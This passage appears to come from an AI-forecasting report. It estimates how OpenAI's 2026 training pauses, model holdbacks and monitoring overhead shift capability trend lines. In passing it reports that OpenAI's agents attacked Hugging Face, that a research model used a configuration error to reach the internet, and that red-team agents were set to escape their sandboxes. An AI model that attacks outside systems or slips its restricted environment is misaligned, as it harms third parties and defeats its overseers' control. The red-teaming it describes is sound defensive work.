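OpenAI's pauses in 2026 offer a small test of whether the trend depends on calendar time or on training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones. The company said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

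In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the break, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

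If a pause stops progress completely, the trend line moves to the right by the length of the pause. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, losing the full 25 days of both pauses would leave the horizon about 12% shorter than the trend predicts. METR's intervals are far too wide for a difference of that size to be detectable. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends down to about half the central estimate, so a pause would have to last four months or more to be detectable in a single measurement.

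The record of releases would also have misled anyone looking for an effect from the first pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing that pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips. The pause came too late in Astra's development to have had much effect on its ability. Any effect would appear in later models, and other companies' models could hide it on a trend line that includes all developers.

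Chips also kept arriving while training was paused. When a company resumes, it can use the larger fleet for a larger run and recover some of the lost time. The length of a pause is therefore closer to an upper limit on the resulting delay than to an estimate of it. This would not hold for a pause that also stopped data centre construction.

A longer, industry-wide pause would make the difference between the axes clearer. Suppose methods normally improve threefold a year, and every developer stops increasing training compute for a year and then resumes fivefold annual growth.

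| During the year | Delay to the crossing date |
|---|---|
| The forecaster leaves the line over release dates unchanged | None |
| Methods keep improving 3× a year | 7 months |
| Methods stop improving too | 12 months |

In the middle row, effective compute grows threefold during the year instead of 15-fold. That is 41% of the normal progress on a logarithmic scale, so the developers lose 59% of a year's progress.

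The new safety requirements may have a longer-lasting effect than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. If the same overhead applied to all research compute, the company would have 83% as much for research as before. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, that would cause a one-time delay of about two months at the 7-month doubling time, without changing the slope. The actual delay should be shorter, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs.

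OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the requirements slow the pace of model releases, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a finished model flattens the trend over release dates without reducing what the company's best model can do. A forecaster who mistook the flatter trend for falling investment would predict too late a date for the next crossing, while the strongest model was already running inside the company.
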